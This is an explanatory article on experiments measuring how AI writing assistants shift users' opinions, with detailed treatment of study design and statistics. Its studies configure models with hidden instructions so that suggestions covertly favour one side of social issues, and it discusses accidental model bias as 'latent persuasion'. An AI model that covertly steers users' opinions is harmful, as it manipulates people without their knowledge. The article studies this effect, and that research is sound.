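# Measuring whether AI writing assistants shift the opinions of their users

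## How can a writing assistant change an opinion without arguing for anything?

A writing assistant uses a language model (a program trained to predict the next words in a text) to suggest, draft or rewrite a person's text. In an experiment at Cornell University, one participant was asked "Should the death penalty be illegal?" and typed "In my view,". The assistant, which the researchers had set to favour making it illegal, offered to finish the sentence by saying that it should be illegal in the United States because it breaches the Eighth Amendment to the Constitution, which forbids cruel and unusual punishment. The participant could accept the suggestion or keep typing. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants then rated their own position on a scale from 1 to 5. Across the issues in the study, those who had seen such suggestions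 were almost half a point closer to the assistant's side than those who had not.

The assistant supplied words for the participant to say to somebody else, but never told the participant that the death penalty was wrong. How this could change someone's mind is less obvious, and harder to measure, than how a good argument could.

### Three kinds of help

The death-penalty assistant gave *inline suggestions*, commonly called autocomplete. These are proposed continuations that appear at the cursor while the user types, and that the user can accept or ignore. According to Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, this is the most common way for AI suggestions to get into people's writing. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, built a research version that resembles Google's Smart Compose and the predictive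 text in Microsoft Outlook. Its suggestions appeared about a second and a half after the writer stopped typing. People often stop typing to decide what to say next, so they may see the model's opinion, without asking for it, while they are still deciding. Readers see the suggested words if the writer accepts them. Otherwise, the suggestion can reach readers only through its effect on the writer.

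A user can also give the model bullet points, or just a position, and get back finished prose. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, had versions of Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT write paragraphs of 100 to 150 words on UK political questions. Sometimes the model received the writer's bullet points, and sometimes only a number from 0 to 100 showing how strongly the writer agreed with a proposition. When it received only the number, every reason in the paragraph came from the model.

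In rewriting, the user already has a text and asks for a better one. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026), a study of students' work with chatbots, treats the line between drafting and revising as important, because a person who asks for a revision has already developed the content. Rewriting is also common. In *AI in the Enterprise*, Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026) classified about 175,000 prompts that people typed into Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat during one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter asked the software to edit text. That count excludes help that people request directly inside a document or an email.

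The strongest evidence on drafting and rewriting is about how readers perceive the writer. Röttger and colleagues showed readers paragraphs from the same people with and without a model's help, and the writers seemed more extreme in the assisted paragraphs. Such distortions were weaker, but still present, when the model had a full paragraph to rewrite rather than only a number. Writers' own opinions could change too, since approving a draft involves reading it. But the two experiments covered here that found changes in writers' beliefs, the death-penalty study and the one by Jakesch and colleagues, both used inline suggestions. Other kinds of help may not have an effect of the same size.

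### Expressed opinion and held opinion

The *expressed opinion* is the position that readers or a classifier (a program that sorts texts into categories) judge a text to take. The *held opinion* is the position that a person reports in a survey, which stands in for what they believe. The *opinion shift* is the change in held opinion that an assistant causes. Jakesch and colleagues measured both expressed and held opinions. Participants wrote a post on whether social media is good for society and later answered a survey question about their overall view. A separate group of 500 judges labelled each sentence of the posts as arguing that social media is good, bad, both or neither.

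A writing assistant can change what people write with little or no change in their opinions. Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos published an early test in 2018, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*. They asked 38 people to review restaurants and similar places they knew, using a phone keyboard that suggested whole phrases. Each person wrote four reviews, two with mostly positive suggestions and two with mostly negative ones. Reviews written with the positive suggestions had more positive content (1.22 against 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2). People also gave star ratings before and after writing. These rose by 0.27 stars with the positive suggestions and by 0.1 with the negative ones, a difference that could be due to chance. With only 38 people, the study may have missed a small shift in opinion.

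Röttger and colleagues report a larger case. Their writers recorded their stance as a number before a model generated any text, yet readers rated the assisted paragraphs 4.5 points more extreme, on a 100-point scale, than paragraphs the same people had written alone. One could object that the model only expressed the writers' opinions more clearly than they had themselves. In support of this, the writers preferred the model's version in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it reflected their opinion better. But most of the writers also said they did not want AI to make their political stances look more extreme, which is hard to reconcile with that explanation.

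A user's opinion may also shift without any change to what they write. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* also reports that some of the people whose views shifted in the death-penalty study had used none of the suggested text. They may have worded their own sentences differently after reading the suggestions, so this doesn't quite prove that a belief can shift while the text stays the same. But it does show that the number of accepted suggestions is not an adequate measure of influence.

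### Latent persuasion

Jakesch and colleagues coined the term *latent persuasion* for this kind of influence, in which a model that produces some views more often than others shifts its users' opinions by "making it easy to express certain views but not others". They present it as an extension of the nudge, which changes behaviour by making one option more convenient, for instance through the order in which a form lists the choices. Anyone can see the order of choices on a form, but a language model's lean shows only across many suggestions, and users, policymakers and even the system's developers may not know it is there.

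No one has to intend this influence, either. A model can be, in their phrase, "opinionated by accident", and Arnold and colleagues had already found a mild case. Their keyboard's language model learned from Yelp restaurant reviews, which are mostly favourable, so they rebalanced the training data to contain equal numbers of reviews at each star rating. The suggestions still leaned positive, and the researchers could not explain why. When human raters compared phrases suggested for the start of a sentence with what the original reviewer had written, they judged the suggestion more positive in 164 of 263 comparisons.

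This makes "persuasion" a slightly odd word for the effect. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) sums up the usual social-science definition, on which persuasion is intentional, does not coerce, and works through symbols, typically language. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines persuasion as influence directed at changing a belief or behaviour, and manipulation as the part of it that deliberately gets round a person's reasoning. An accidental lean is neither directed nor deliberate, so under these definitions it is not persuasion or manipulation. Mor Naaman, a Cornell information scientist who worked on the 2023 experiment and the death-penalty one, told Science News that the effect is "the subtlest of manipulations". That description fits the experiments, where researchers chose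 the bias, better than it fits an accidental lean. The definition matters in practice because a company that defines the risk as persuasion or manipulation will tend to build tests for intentional persuasion.

### The contrast with a chatbot that argues

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied models instructed to move people towards a set position on a political issue. Almost 77,000 UK adults each talked with one of 19 models, for nine minutes on average. The researchers counted 466,769 checkable factual claims by the models, which tended to persuade more when they packed more such claims into a conversation. A person in one of these conversations can see that the model is arguing for a position, and can weigh the argument, dispute it or leave.

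In co-writing, the assistant's text is addressed to the essay's readers and appears to come from the user. The sentence about the Eighth Amendment did contain an argument, but it was worded as the user's own ("In my view"). The user has no opponent to answer, and asks something more like "can I live with this sentence?" than "is this true?". Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people straight after they had written with an opinionated model (one that produces one side of an issue more often than the other), replaying the session on screen for them to comment on. One interviewee described the rule as "if I agreed with it, I would leave it in". Another had planned to write mostly about the good side of social media, but accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". The interviewees felt in control throughout, since they could always delete the words later.

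### Why the usual persuasion test misses it

The standard way to test a model's persuasiveness is to ask people how far they agree with a statement, show them something the model wrote, and ask again. Hackenburg and colleagues did this with both 200-word messages and conversations. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, ran a more elaborate version on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, exchanged at least five turns of chat with a model instructed to argue for one side, and rated the belief again. A comparison group read information cards instead of chatting.

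A writing assistant's bias lies in which of many possible continuations it tends to offer, so there is no single message to show a volunteer. Any one suggestion may look like a fair point on its own. In the death-penalty study, roughly three-quarters of the participants who wrote with the biased assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News.

The volunteer in a standard test also writes nothing, so the test can't measure any effect of writing itself. That effect seems to be real. PsyPost's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* reports that in the death-penalty study, autocomplete shifted people's opinions more than the same arguments did as a static list. Format also matters for chatbots. Hackenburg and colleagues found GPT-4o 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a written message, which is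 a good reason not to apply a score from one format to another.

Telling a model to persuade is a useful way to test what it can do on request, but it can miss an accidental lean, which needs no instruction. Even the milder condition in the Google DeepMind test, which does not tell the model to use manipulative tactics, gives it a covert goal. A model could refuse every request for propaganda, look harmless on such a test, and still complete most sentences about the death penalty in a way that favors the same side. The test also measures only the effect on the person who saw the message, while co-written text reaches readers who never used the assistant.

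A defender of the standard test could reply that it would measure part of the effect, because suggestions contain arguments, and arguments also persuade people who only read them. That is fair, and the test would give a rough idea of how convincing the model's arguments are. But it would not show which arguments the model offers without being asked, or how many people it offers them to.

### Reading the numbers

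People who choose to use a writing assistant differ from people who don't, in their jobs, their age, and perhaps their confidence as writers, so comparing the two groups' opinions reveals little about the assistant's effect. In *random assignment*, researchers use chance to decide who gets which version of the task, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Of the 1,506 people Jakesch and colleagues assigned this way, 508 had an assistant that favoured social media, 491 had one that criticised it, and 507 had none. The last group is the *control group*, which shows what people would have written and believed without an assistant.

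An *effect size* (d) puts results from different scales on a common footing. It is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. The judges' labels gave each post in this experiment a score between −1 (social media is bad) and 1 (it is good). Posts from each assisted group sat about 0.29 away from the control group's average, in the assistant's direction, and the standard deviation was 0.58:

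d = 0.29 / 0.58 = 0.5

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average assisted post leaned further toward the assistant's position than about 69% of the control group's posts. Researchers conventionally call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, although Jakesch and colleagues describe their 0.5 as large. The survey answers moved less than the posts, with a d of about 0.2.

Another sample of people would have given a slightly different figure. A *95% confidence interval* expresses that uncertainty as a range. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and recalculated the range each time, about 95 in 100 of the ranges would contain the true value. For the difference of 0.29, the interval runs from 0.25 to 0.33. Zero is well outside it, so chance is a poor explanation for the difference. When the interval includes zero, as it does for the star ratings of the 38 reviewers, researchers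 say that the result is not statistically significant. The data are then consistent with no effect, but they don't show that there is none.

*Preregistration* guards against chance findings. A team that measures many outcomes, and could analyse each in several ways, will probably find something striking by luck, so researchers file a dated plan of what they will measure and how before they collect data. Röttger and colleagues, who measured 29 outcomes, filed plans for all five of their studies and note where they departed from them. For example, they had planned to analyse how heavily writers edited the model's paragraphs. Writers edited only 23% of them, mostly in minor ways, so the team instead recorded whether a writer had made any edit, and reported the original measure in a supplement.

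## How do researchers set up an experiment that can detect the change?

Jakesch and colleagues published their software and data, and Bhat and colleagues later reused both, so readers can follow this experiment in detail. Participants saw the question about social media on a copy of a Reddit page and had to reply in at least five sentences. The researchers found the question on ProCon.org, a website about controversial issues. They wanted a political topic that anyone could write about and on which few people had entrenched views. Choosing such a topic makes a change easier to detect, but the result may not carry over to issues on which people have already made up their minds.

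### Making the model take a side

The researchers steered the model, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3, toward one opinion with instructions that participants didn't see. Before sending a participant's text to the model, the software added an instruction at the start of the text to explain why social media is good for society (or bad, for the other group).

In early trials, the instruction worked until a participant argued strongly for the other side. After three complaints about social media, for example, the most natural continuation is a fourth. To counter this, the researchers added a second hidden instruction just before the participant's most recent sentence, asking for one sentence "continuing the essay explaining why social media is good" (or bad). This instruction moved along with the text, so the model kept arguing for the assigned side even when the writer disagreed. The researchers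 also tried fine-tuning, or further training on chosen examples, but the fine-tuned models did not express the intended opinion consistently.

The software requested a suggestion whenever a participant stopped typing for 750 milliseconds. Each suggestion was at least two sentences long and appeared letter by letter, at an irregular pace meant to resemble a co-author's typing. Participants could accept it one word at a time with the tab key or a button, or ask for a different one. Accepting word by word lets a writer take the first half of a sentence and finish it differently, and researchers can see in the log where the writer departed from the suggestion.

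Researchers also have to check that the model did what they intended. Otherwise, if opinions do not change, they cannot tell whether the assistant was unpersuasive or the model failed to follow its instructions. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label a sample of the suggestions. Of the full sentences that the model proposed, 86% supported the intended side and 8% were balanced. When the model completed a sentence that the participant had begun, only 62% of its suggestions supported the intended side and 19% were balanced. The lower figure is unsurprising, since it is hard to complete "The worst thing about social media is" with praise. The experiment therefore measures the effect of suggestions that mostly, but not always, favored the intended side.

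### Recording the text and the belief

The platform logged what participants typed, what the model suggested, which words they accepted and how long they paused over a suggestion. Researchers can use these logs to trace how a post was written, but a person still has to identify its argument. The researchers split the posts into 9,223 sentences and asked each judge to label 25. When more than one judge labeled a sentence, they agreed 84.1% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.76.

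Labelling single sentences is quick and fairly reliable, but it loses context. "Social media also helps to create a sense of community" counts as praise even if the writer later dismisses the point. Röttger and colleagues avoided this problem by having readers rate whole paragraphs. The readers were not told which paragraphs a model had helped to write.

The central question about held opinion was "Overall, would you say social media is good for society?" The researchers did not ask it straight after the writing task because they worried that the link between the two would be too obvious. They asked about the assistant after all the opinion questions, since asking earlier whether its suggestions were balanced would have hinted at the study's purpose.

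### What each comparison group isolates

Thinking and writing about an issue for a few minutes can itself change people's opinions, so researchers have one group write without an assistant. The difference between this group's opinions and those of an assisted group is the effect of the assistant as a whole, including the side it favors, its interruptions, the effort it saves and the polished prose it supplies.

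Researchers can isolate the effect of an assistant's lean by comparing people who use assistants with opposite leans. Both assistants interrupt the writer and produce fluent sentences, so a difference in opinion between the two groups must come from the direction of the suggestions.

*A static list of the same arguments* tests whether reading the arguments is enough to explain the shift. The death-penalty study included such a group in the first of its two experiments, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in schools. According to PsyPost, this group read the model's arguments before they began to write. The list had a weaker effect than autocomplete, which shows that the format matters. But the two formats differ in several ways, and the comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. People saw the list once, at the start, while autocomplete suggestions of about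 24 words kept appearing as they typed.

*A neutral assistant* would help without favouring a side, which would show how using any assistant affects opinions. Some chatbot studies include a similar condition. In *DeliberationBench* (2026), which compared how several models influenced people's policy views, a quarter of the participants talked with the chatbot about travel instead of policy, so they used a chatbot without hearing anything about the issue.

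"Neutral" could mean at least two things for a writing assistant. The assistant could suggest arguments for each side equally often, or it could continue in the direction the writer has already taken, as GPT-3 tended to do before the researchers added the second instruction. The second kind of assistant might make supporters more supportive and critics more critical. The group's average would then stay the same, and researchers would have to look at individual changes or the spread of the answers to detect the effect.

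None of the main experiments with biased suggestions appears to have had a neutral assistant:

| Experiment | No assistant | Opposite leans on the same topic | Static list | Neutral assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arnold and colleagues, reviews | No | Yes | No | No |
| Jakesch and colleagues, social media | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Death-penalty study, first experiment | Yes | No | Yes | None reported |
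| Death-penalty study, second experiment | Yes | No | None reported | None reported |

In the second experiment of the death-penalty study, the researchers also told some groups about the bias, either before or after they wrote, to test whether a warning weakens the effect. The assistant leaned liberal on some of the four issues and conservative on others, so a general drift to the left or right could not explain the results. But on any one issue, it leaned the same way for everyone who had it.

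The effect of merely having an assistant is less of a concern in the social media experiment. Its two assisted groups ended up 0.22 and 0.19 standard deviations from the group without an assistant, in opposite directions. If merely having an assistant had made people think better of social media, the first distance would have been clearly larger than the second. The distances were similar, so this effect was probably small. The death-penalty study has no such check, and some of the gap on each issue could come from using an assistant at all.

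Without a group that uses a neutral assistant, researchers also can't tell how a biased assistant compares with the one people would otherwise use. For many users that would be an ordinary assistant, and Röttger and colleagues found that ordinary assistants change text too. A group with no assistant is therefore a poor substitute for a group with a neutral one.

### From answers to an estimate

The simplest estimate of the opinion shift is the *difference in means*, which is the average answer in the assisted group minus the average in the control group. If the assisted group averages 3.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 after writing and the control group averages 3.0, the estimated shift is 0.3 points.

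If the researchers also have a baseline, they can allow for differences that existed from the start. Suppose the assisted group began at 3.1, by luck, and the control group at 3.0. One option is to compare *change from baseline* with change in the control group:

(3.3 − 3.1) − (3.0 − 3.0) = 0.2

Researchers subtract the control group's change from the treatment group's because opinions also move for other reasons, such as a news story between the two surveys. The second death-penalty experiment, with 1,097 participants, measured baseline opinions weeks before the writing task. PsyPost reports that the control group's opinions did not shift, so the subtraction made little difference there.

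The other option is *adjustment for baseline*. Subtracting the whole of the starting gap assumes that it would have lasted in full, whereas people with unusually high or low first answers tend to give more ordinary ones the next time. A regression, which fits an equation to everybody's answers, estimates how much of a starting difference usually persists. If that share is 0.7, the estimate is:

0.3 − 0.7 × (3.1 − 3.0) = 0.23

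Under random assignment, all three methods give the right answer on average. Their relative precision depends on r, the correlation between people's first and second answers, which here ranges from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (one predicts the other perfectly). If the answers are equally spread out both times, adjustment multiplies the variance of the estimate (the square of its standard error) by 1 − r² compared with the difference in means, and the change method multiplies it by 2(1 − r). When r is 0.7, these factors are 0.51 and 0.60, so both methods help. When r is 0.4, they are 0.84 and 1.20, so adjustment still helps but the change method is less precise than the difference in means. In a large sample, adjustment is never less precise than the change method, so it is the better default.

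### How many people it takes

Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect (80% *power*) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For a difference in means between two equal groups, the number of people needed is:

n per group = 15.7 / d²

The 15.7 comes from 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)². An estimate counts as significant at the 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For this to happen in 80% of repeated experiments, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors further out. The 2 is there because both averages are uncertain. For an effect of d = 0.2, about the size of the opinion shift in the social media experiment:

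15.7 / 0.2² = 15.7 / 0.04 ≈ 390 people per group

Halving the effect quadruples the required sample size, so detecting d = 0.1 takes about 1,570 people per group. Jakesch and colleagues, who based their sample size on pilot studies, had roughly 500 per group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.18. They would probably have missed a shift half as large. Comparing two kinds of influence requires especially large samples. If autocomplete shifts opinions by 0.2 and a static list by 0.1, the difference to detect is only 0.1.

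The n in the formula is the number of people, not the number of sentences. Nine thousand labelled sentences are not nine thousand independent observations, because sentences by the same writer tend to express similar opinions.

A good baseline multiplies the number of people needed by 1 − r², the factor given above. With a correlation of 0.7, that number falls from 390 per group to about 200.

### Asking for the baseline

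Asking people for their opinion before they use the assistant may hide part of the effect, because people who have just declared a position may feel committed to it and resist changing their answer later. For this reason, Jakesch and colleagues chose not to ask beforehand.

Political scientists have tested whether asking participants for their opinion before an experiment distorts its results. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs with and without a prior question in six studies and found that both tended to give the same results. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran six well-known experiments with 13,163 US adults, on subjects such as foreign aid and genetically modified food, and randomly chose which participants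 would answer the opinion question in advance. Asking first shrank the measured effects by about 20% on average, but it also cut the standard error roughly in half, and they still recommend it for most purposes.

With a 20% loss, a writing assistant's shift of 0.2 would be measured as 0.16. Detecting it would take about 610 people per group if asking first didn't improve precision. With a correlation of 0.7 between the two answers, it takes about 310, fewer than the 390 needed with no baseline. The two designs need the same number of people at a correlation of 0.6. Below that, asking first loses more statistical power than it gains, and at any correlation the estimate will be somewhat too low.

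Measuring the baseline weeks earlier, as the second death-penalty experiment did, should make it harder for people to remember their first answer. Jordan and colleagues can't confirm that this removes the problem, because they varied the distance between questions only within a single survey, where more distance did not help. Some people will also fail to return for the second session. If researchers assign people to groups only when they return, the comparison stays fair, but the result describes only the kind of person who returns.

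Jakesch and colleagues instead asked participants at the end of the study what they had thought of social media before taking part. But the assistant had already shifted these recollections by 0.14 standard deviations. If that figure is the difference from the control group, subtracting recalled opinions from final ones would reduce a shift of about 0.2 standard deviations to roughly 0.06, hiding most of the effect. The researchers knew this and used the recalled opinions only as a rough guide to whether participants had agreed with the assistant to begin with.

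Researchers also cannot rely on asking people whether they changed their minds. Jordan and colleagues asked participants this in three of their experiments. Among those whose answers had changed, half reported no change and another 11% reported a change in the wrong direction.

### Participants who guess the purpose

A *demand effect* arises when participants work out what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. The usual defences are to separate the key question from the treatment and to surround it with *distractor questions* on other subjects, as the death-penalty study did. Delaying the question otherwise seems to do little harm. *Survey item placement has little effect on data quality or treatment-effect estimates* (2026) reports five surveys with 15,159 people in which a question's position made little difference.

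Researchers can also ask participants afterwards what they thought the study was about. In the social media experiment, most thought it was about opinions on social media or how people use writing assistants. About 14% mentioned the assistant's possible effect on opinions. For this 14% alone to produce an average shift of 0.2 standard deviations, each of them would have had to move by about 1.4, which is a large change to make just to please the researchers. Others may have suspected the purpose without mentioning it. But to please the researchers, they would also have had to notice which way the assistant leaned, and most did not.

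Other survey experiments also suggest that knowing a study's purpose has little effect on people's answers. In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published designs with more than 12,000 people and told a random selection of them what the researchers were testing. This did not change the results. Even offering money for the expected answer had no detectable effect on average, although it did in some of the experiments. Most of the tasks were brief, such as reading a news article, whereas writing with an assistant is more involving. A review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, also concludes that good design is normally enough to deal with these effects.

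If researchers still suspect that participants are answering to please them, they can measure that effect directly. De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, propose creating this pressure on purpose. A team could tell some participants that it expects answers to move towards the assistant's side, and tell others that it expects the opposite. If the estimated shift stays well above zero under both messages, a wish to please is unlikely to explain it.

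### Participants who hurry or leave

Jakesch and colleagues recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money, and paid them $1.50 for a task that took about six minutes. Participants who want to finish quickly have an obvious reason to press the tab key to accept a suggestion, regardless of its content. The researchers excluded the 8% who failed an attention check before the task. They also found that the assistant's effect on posts was larger among people who wrote for less than 160 seconds (0.38 on the scale from −1 to 1) than among those who wrote for four to six minutes (0.20). Haste therefore probably contributed to the effect on the text but doesn't seem to account for all of it.

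Splitting participants by writing time can mislead, because the assistant can change how long people take. The fast writers in the assisted groups may be different kinds of people from the fast writers in the control group. Discouraging haste during the task is safer. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024), an experiment on gender stereotypes in stories written with predictive text, warned participants the first time they took more than 90% of a story's words from the suggestions. The warning went to 28.5% of the people who had suggestions. Before the final questions, everyone also watched a one-minute video of kittens, so that phrases from the writing task would be less fresh in their minds.

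Such warnings make the experiment less realistic, because real users are often in a hurry and nobody warns them. If participants don't rush, the experiment measures the effect on careful writers, which may be smaller than the effect in everyday use.

Dropout does little damage if it is equal across groups, but it is a more serious threat if it differs between them. In the social media experiment, 6% of the people admitted to the task did not finish it. If critics of social media left because the assistant that favoured it irritated them, the remaining users in that group would look more favourable to social media even though nobody had changed their mind.

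Researchers can cause the same imbalance when they clean their data. To analyze how people write, Bhat and colleagues removed damaged logs and sessions with unusual writing or pause times. This cut the control group by 9% (from 507 people to 462) and each assisted group by about 17% (from 508 to 423 and from 491 to 406). These exclusions do not affect the original paper's estimate of the opinion shift, but similar ones could bias a study of opinions. If the extra 8% scored one standard deviation below the rest of their group, removing them would raise the group's average by about 0.08 standard deviations, a large part of an effect of 0.2. Researchers can guard against this by reporting losses for each group and preregistering their exclusion rules.

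### Why users who accept suggestions are not a fair comparison

In the social media experiment, about one in four participants with an assistant accepted none of its suggestions. Excluding them, or comparing them with participants who accepted some, would bias the results, because only the offer of an assistant was random. Participants chose which suggestions to accept, and those who already agreed with the assistant accepted more.

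An invented example shows how misleading the comparison can be. Suppose an assistant praises social media but doesn't change anyone's opinion. Of its 1,000 users, 500 like social media and 500 dislike it. Among those who like it, 90% accept at least one suggestion, compared with 60% of those who dislike it.

- Of the 750 people who accepted something, 450 like social media, which is 60%.
- Of the 250 who accepted nothing, 50 like it, which is 20%.

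The assistant caused none of the 40-percentage-point gap, even though it looks like a powerful effect. Comparing only the accepting users with the control group would also mislead, because it would show a 10-point difference (60% against 50%).

The *intent-to-treat effect* avoids this by counting all participants in the group they were randomly assigned to, whether or not they used what they were given. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), which includes an experiment on persuasion by chatbots, reports results for all 1,523 participants alongside a *per-protocol* analysis, which keeps only the 1,470 who followed the procedure. The choice of analysis matters little when the two samples are this close, but it would matter a great deal if a quarter of participants ignored the writing assistant.

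Researchers in many fields estimate a treatment's effect on the people who took it by dividing the intent-to-treat effect by the share who took it. If the intent-to-treat effect were a shift of 0.2 and 75% of people accepted at least one suggestion, the estimate would be about 0.27. But this calculation assumes that the assistant has no effect on people who accept nothing, and reading the suggestions could still influence them.

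The same caution applies to the reported shift in opinion among the roughly 30% of participants in the first death-penalty experiment who accepted no suggested words. They chose to accept nothing, so they are not a random sample either. This bias probably makes them look less influenced than they were, because people who reject every suggestion are more likely to have disagreed with the assistant from the start. That makes the result more believable, though it is weaker evidence than the randomized comparison.

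Counts of the suggestions people saw have a similar problem. Bhat and colleagues found that participants wrote more about a topic, such as mental health, when more of the suggestions they saw were about it. But the model based its suggestions on what the participant had just typed, so the writing could also have influenced the suggestions.

To measure how much accepting a suggestion shifts opinions beyond the effect of reading it, researchers would also have to randomize who can accept suggestions. They could show everyone the same kind of suggestions but disable the tab key, which accepts them, for a random half.

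## What did the experiments with deliberately biased assistants find?

Researchers first looked for the effect in reviews, where a writer's opinion is easy to score. In the 2018 keyboard experiment by Arnold and colleagues, slanted suggestions changed what people wrote about restaurants without clearly changing their star ratings. Bhat, Agashe and colleagues (2022), in *Interacting with next-phrase suggestions*, studied people reviewing films with suggestions that leaned positive or negative. Writers who agreed with the lean mostly didn't notice it. One of them assumed that the suggestions were negative because the system knew the film was bad. A writer who disliked a film that the suggestions praised did notice the lean, and said, "Even if I was putting in negative views, it was coming out positively".

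Both studies dealt with matters of taste. Jakesch and colleagues instead studied a public issue, with a sample large enough to detect a change in belief.

### What people wrote about social media

People who wrote without an assistant were slightly critical of social media, arguing that it is bad for society in 38% of their sentences and good in 28%. Their posts tended to open with two favourable sentences, followed by two critical ones and a critical conclusion. People with an assistant followed much the same order, but their posts leaned further towards the assistant's side throughout.

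Jakesch and colleagues report that people with the favourable assistant were 2.04 times "more likely" than the control group to argue that social media is good (95% confidence interval 1.83 to 2.30). People with the critical assistant were 2.0 times "more likely" to argue that it is bad (1.79 to 2.24). The paper doesn't label these figures as odds ratios, but they almost certainly are, given its other numbers and its use of logistic regression, which normally produces them. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so doubling the odds is not the same as doubling the chance.

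Suppose the critical assistant really had doubled the share of critical sentences, from 38% to 76%. On the scale from −1 to 1, the control group's average was about 0.28 − 0.38 = −0.10, and the average for this group was 0.29 lower, or −0.39. To get that average with 76% critical sentences, another 37% would have to be favourable, which adds up to 113%. If the odds doubled instead, the numbers fit:

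odds in the control group: 0.38 / 0.62 = 0.61

doubled: 1.23

as a share of sentences: 1.23 / (1 + 1.23) = 55%

The share of critical sentences therefore rose from 38% to roughly 55% with the critical assistant. The same calculation puts the rise in favourable sentences at 28% to roughly 44% with the favourable assistant. In both cases, people were about one and a half times as likely to argue the assistant's side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) overstates this result by saying users were "twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant", and it also refers to paragraphs when the measure was sentences.

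A rise of 16 or 17 percentage points is still large, and it happened even though participants did most of the writing. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggested text. They wrote another 25% jointly with the model, usually by typing the first words and letting it finish the sentence. Only 11.5% of sentences came entirely from the model, though one person in ten let it write more than three-quarters of the post.

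The accepted text could nevertheless account for most of the change. If it supported the intended side as often as the suggestions that the judges labelled (86% for full sentences, 62% for completions), and participants' own sentences were just like the control group's, the share of favourable sentences with the favourable assistant would be:

0.115 × 0.86 + 0.25 × 0.62 + 0.63 × 0.28 = 43%

That is almost exactly the 44% worked out above. For the critical assistant, the same calculation gives 49%, somewhat short of 55%. This is only a rough check, since people choose which suggestions to accept, and the acceptance rates combine both assistants. But it means the posts alone are weak evidence that people changed their minds, because someone who accepts a ready-made sentence to save effort would produce the same pattern.

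Convenience probably doesn't explain the whole effect, though, since the smaller effect among people who wrote for four to six minutes still had a d of 0.34.

### What they said they believed

The survey is better evidence of belief. In the control group, 35% said social media is good for society, 33% said it is not, and the rest were undecided. Among people who had written with the favourable assistant, 45% said it is good. The effect size was d = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and d = 0.19 for the critical one. With about 500 people per group, the 95% confidence intervals are roughly 0.10 to 0.34 and 0.07 to 0.31, respectively. The effect is therefore probably real, but its size is uncertain by a factor of three or more.

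Ten more supporters in every hundred users is a large shift for a task of about six minutes. Much of it could have come from undecided people rather than critics, since about a third of the control group had no firm view. The researchers deliberately gave the model a strong bias to find out what such a model could do, and they expected most real products to be less biased. On the other hand, each participant used the assistant only once.

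Few participants noticed the assistant's bias. When its suggestions supported their view, only 10% disagreed that they were "balanced and reasonable". When the suggestions opposed their view, 30% disagreed, but more than half still agreed. Participants also tended to consider the assistant knowledgeable. Even among those whose view it opposed, only 15% said it lacked knowledge or expertise.

These figures somewhat overstate how unaware people were. The survey asked about "reasonable" and "balanced" in one question, and a participant could find every suggestion reasonable while noticing that they all favored the same side. The researchers also relied on opinions that people recalled afterwards, which the assistant had already shifted, to identify who had agreed with it from the start. Some of those people may have been persuaded by it.

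About 34% of the people on the assistant's side thought it had affected their argument, compared with about 20% of those on the other side, even though the other side had more room to move toward its view. The question's wording may explain this. Participants were asked whether the assistant had "inspired or changed" their thinking and argument, and someone who picked up an extra point for their own side could fairly say yes.

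### Five more contentious issues

In the death-penalty study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026) tested whether the effect extends to issues on which more people have already taken a side. They ran two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total.

In the first experiment, on standardized testing in schools, the assistant used a version of GPT-3.5 set to favour the tests. PsyPost reports that people who wrote with it ended up nearly half a point more in favour of the tests than the control group on a five-point scale, a larger shift than the static list produced.

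Comparing the half-point shift with the 0.2 standard deviations in the social media experiment requires knowing how widely the answers were spread. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) provide a rough guide in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They asked Americans about a universal basic income on five-point scales, and a difference of 0.49 points equalled 0.36 standard deviations. If opinions on standardized testing are about as spread out, the half-point shift was roughly a third of a standard deviation. That would be larger than the shift in the social media experiment, though the two confidence intervals could well overlap.

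In the second experiment, 1,097 people wrote about one of four issues: the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms, or fracking (breaking up rock to extract oil and gas). People who wrote with the assistant, which used GPT-4, moved from their baseline opinions towards its side, while the control group did not. This is the best evidence so far that an assistant can shift political opinions, because it rules out the possibility that the assisted group started out closer to the assistant's position.

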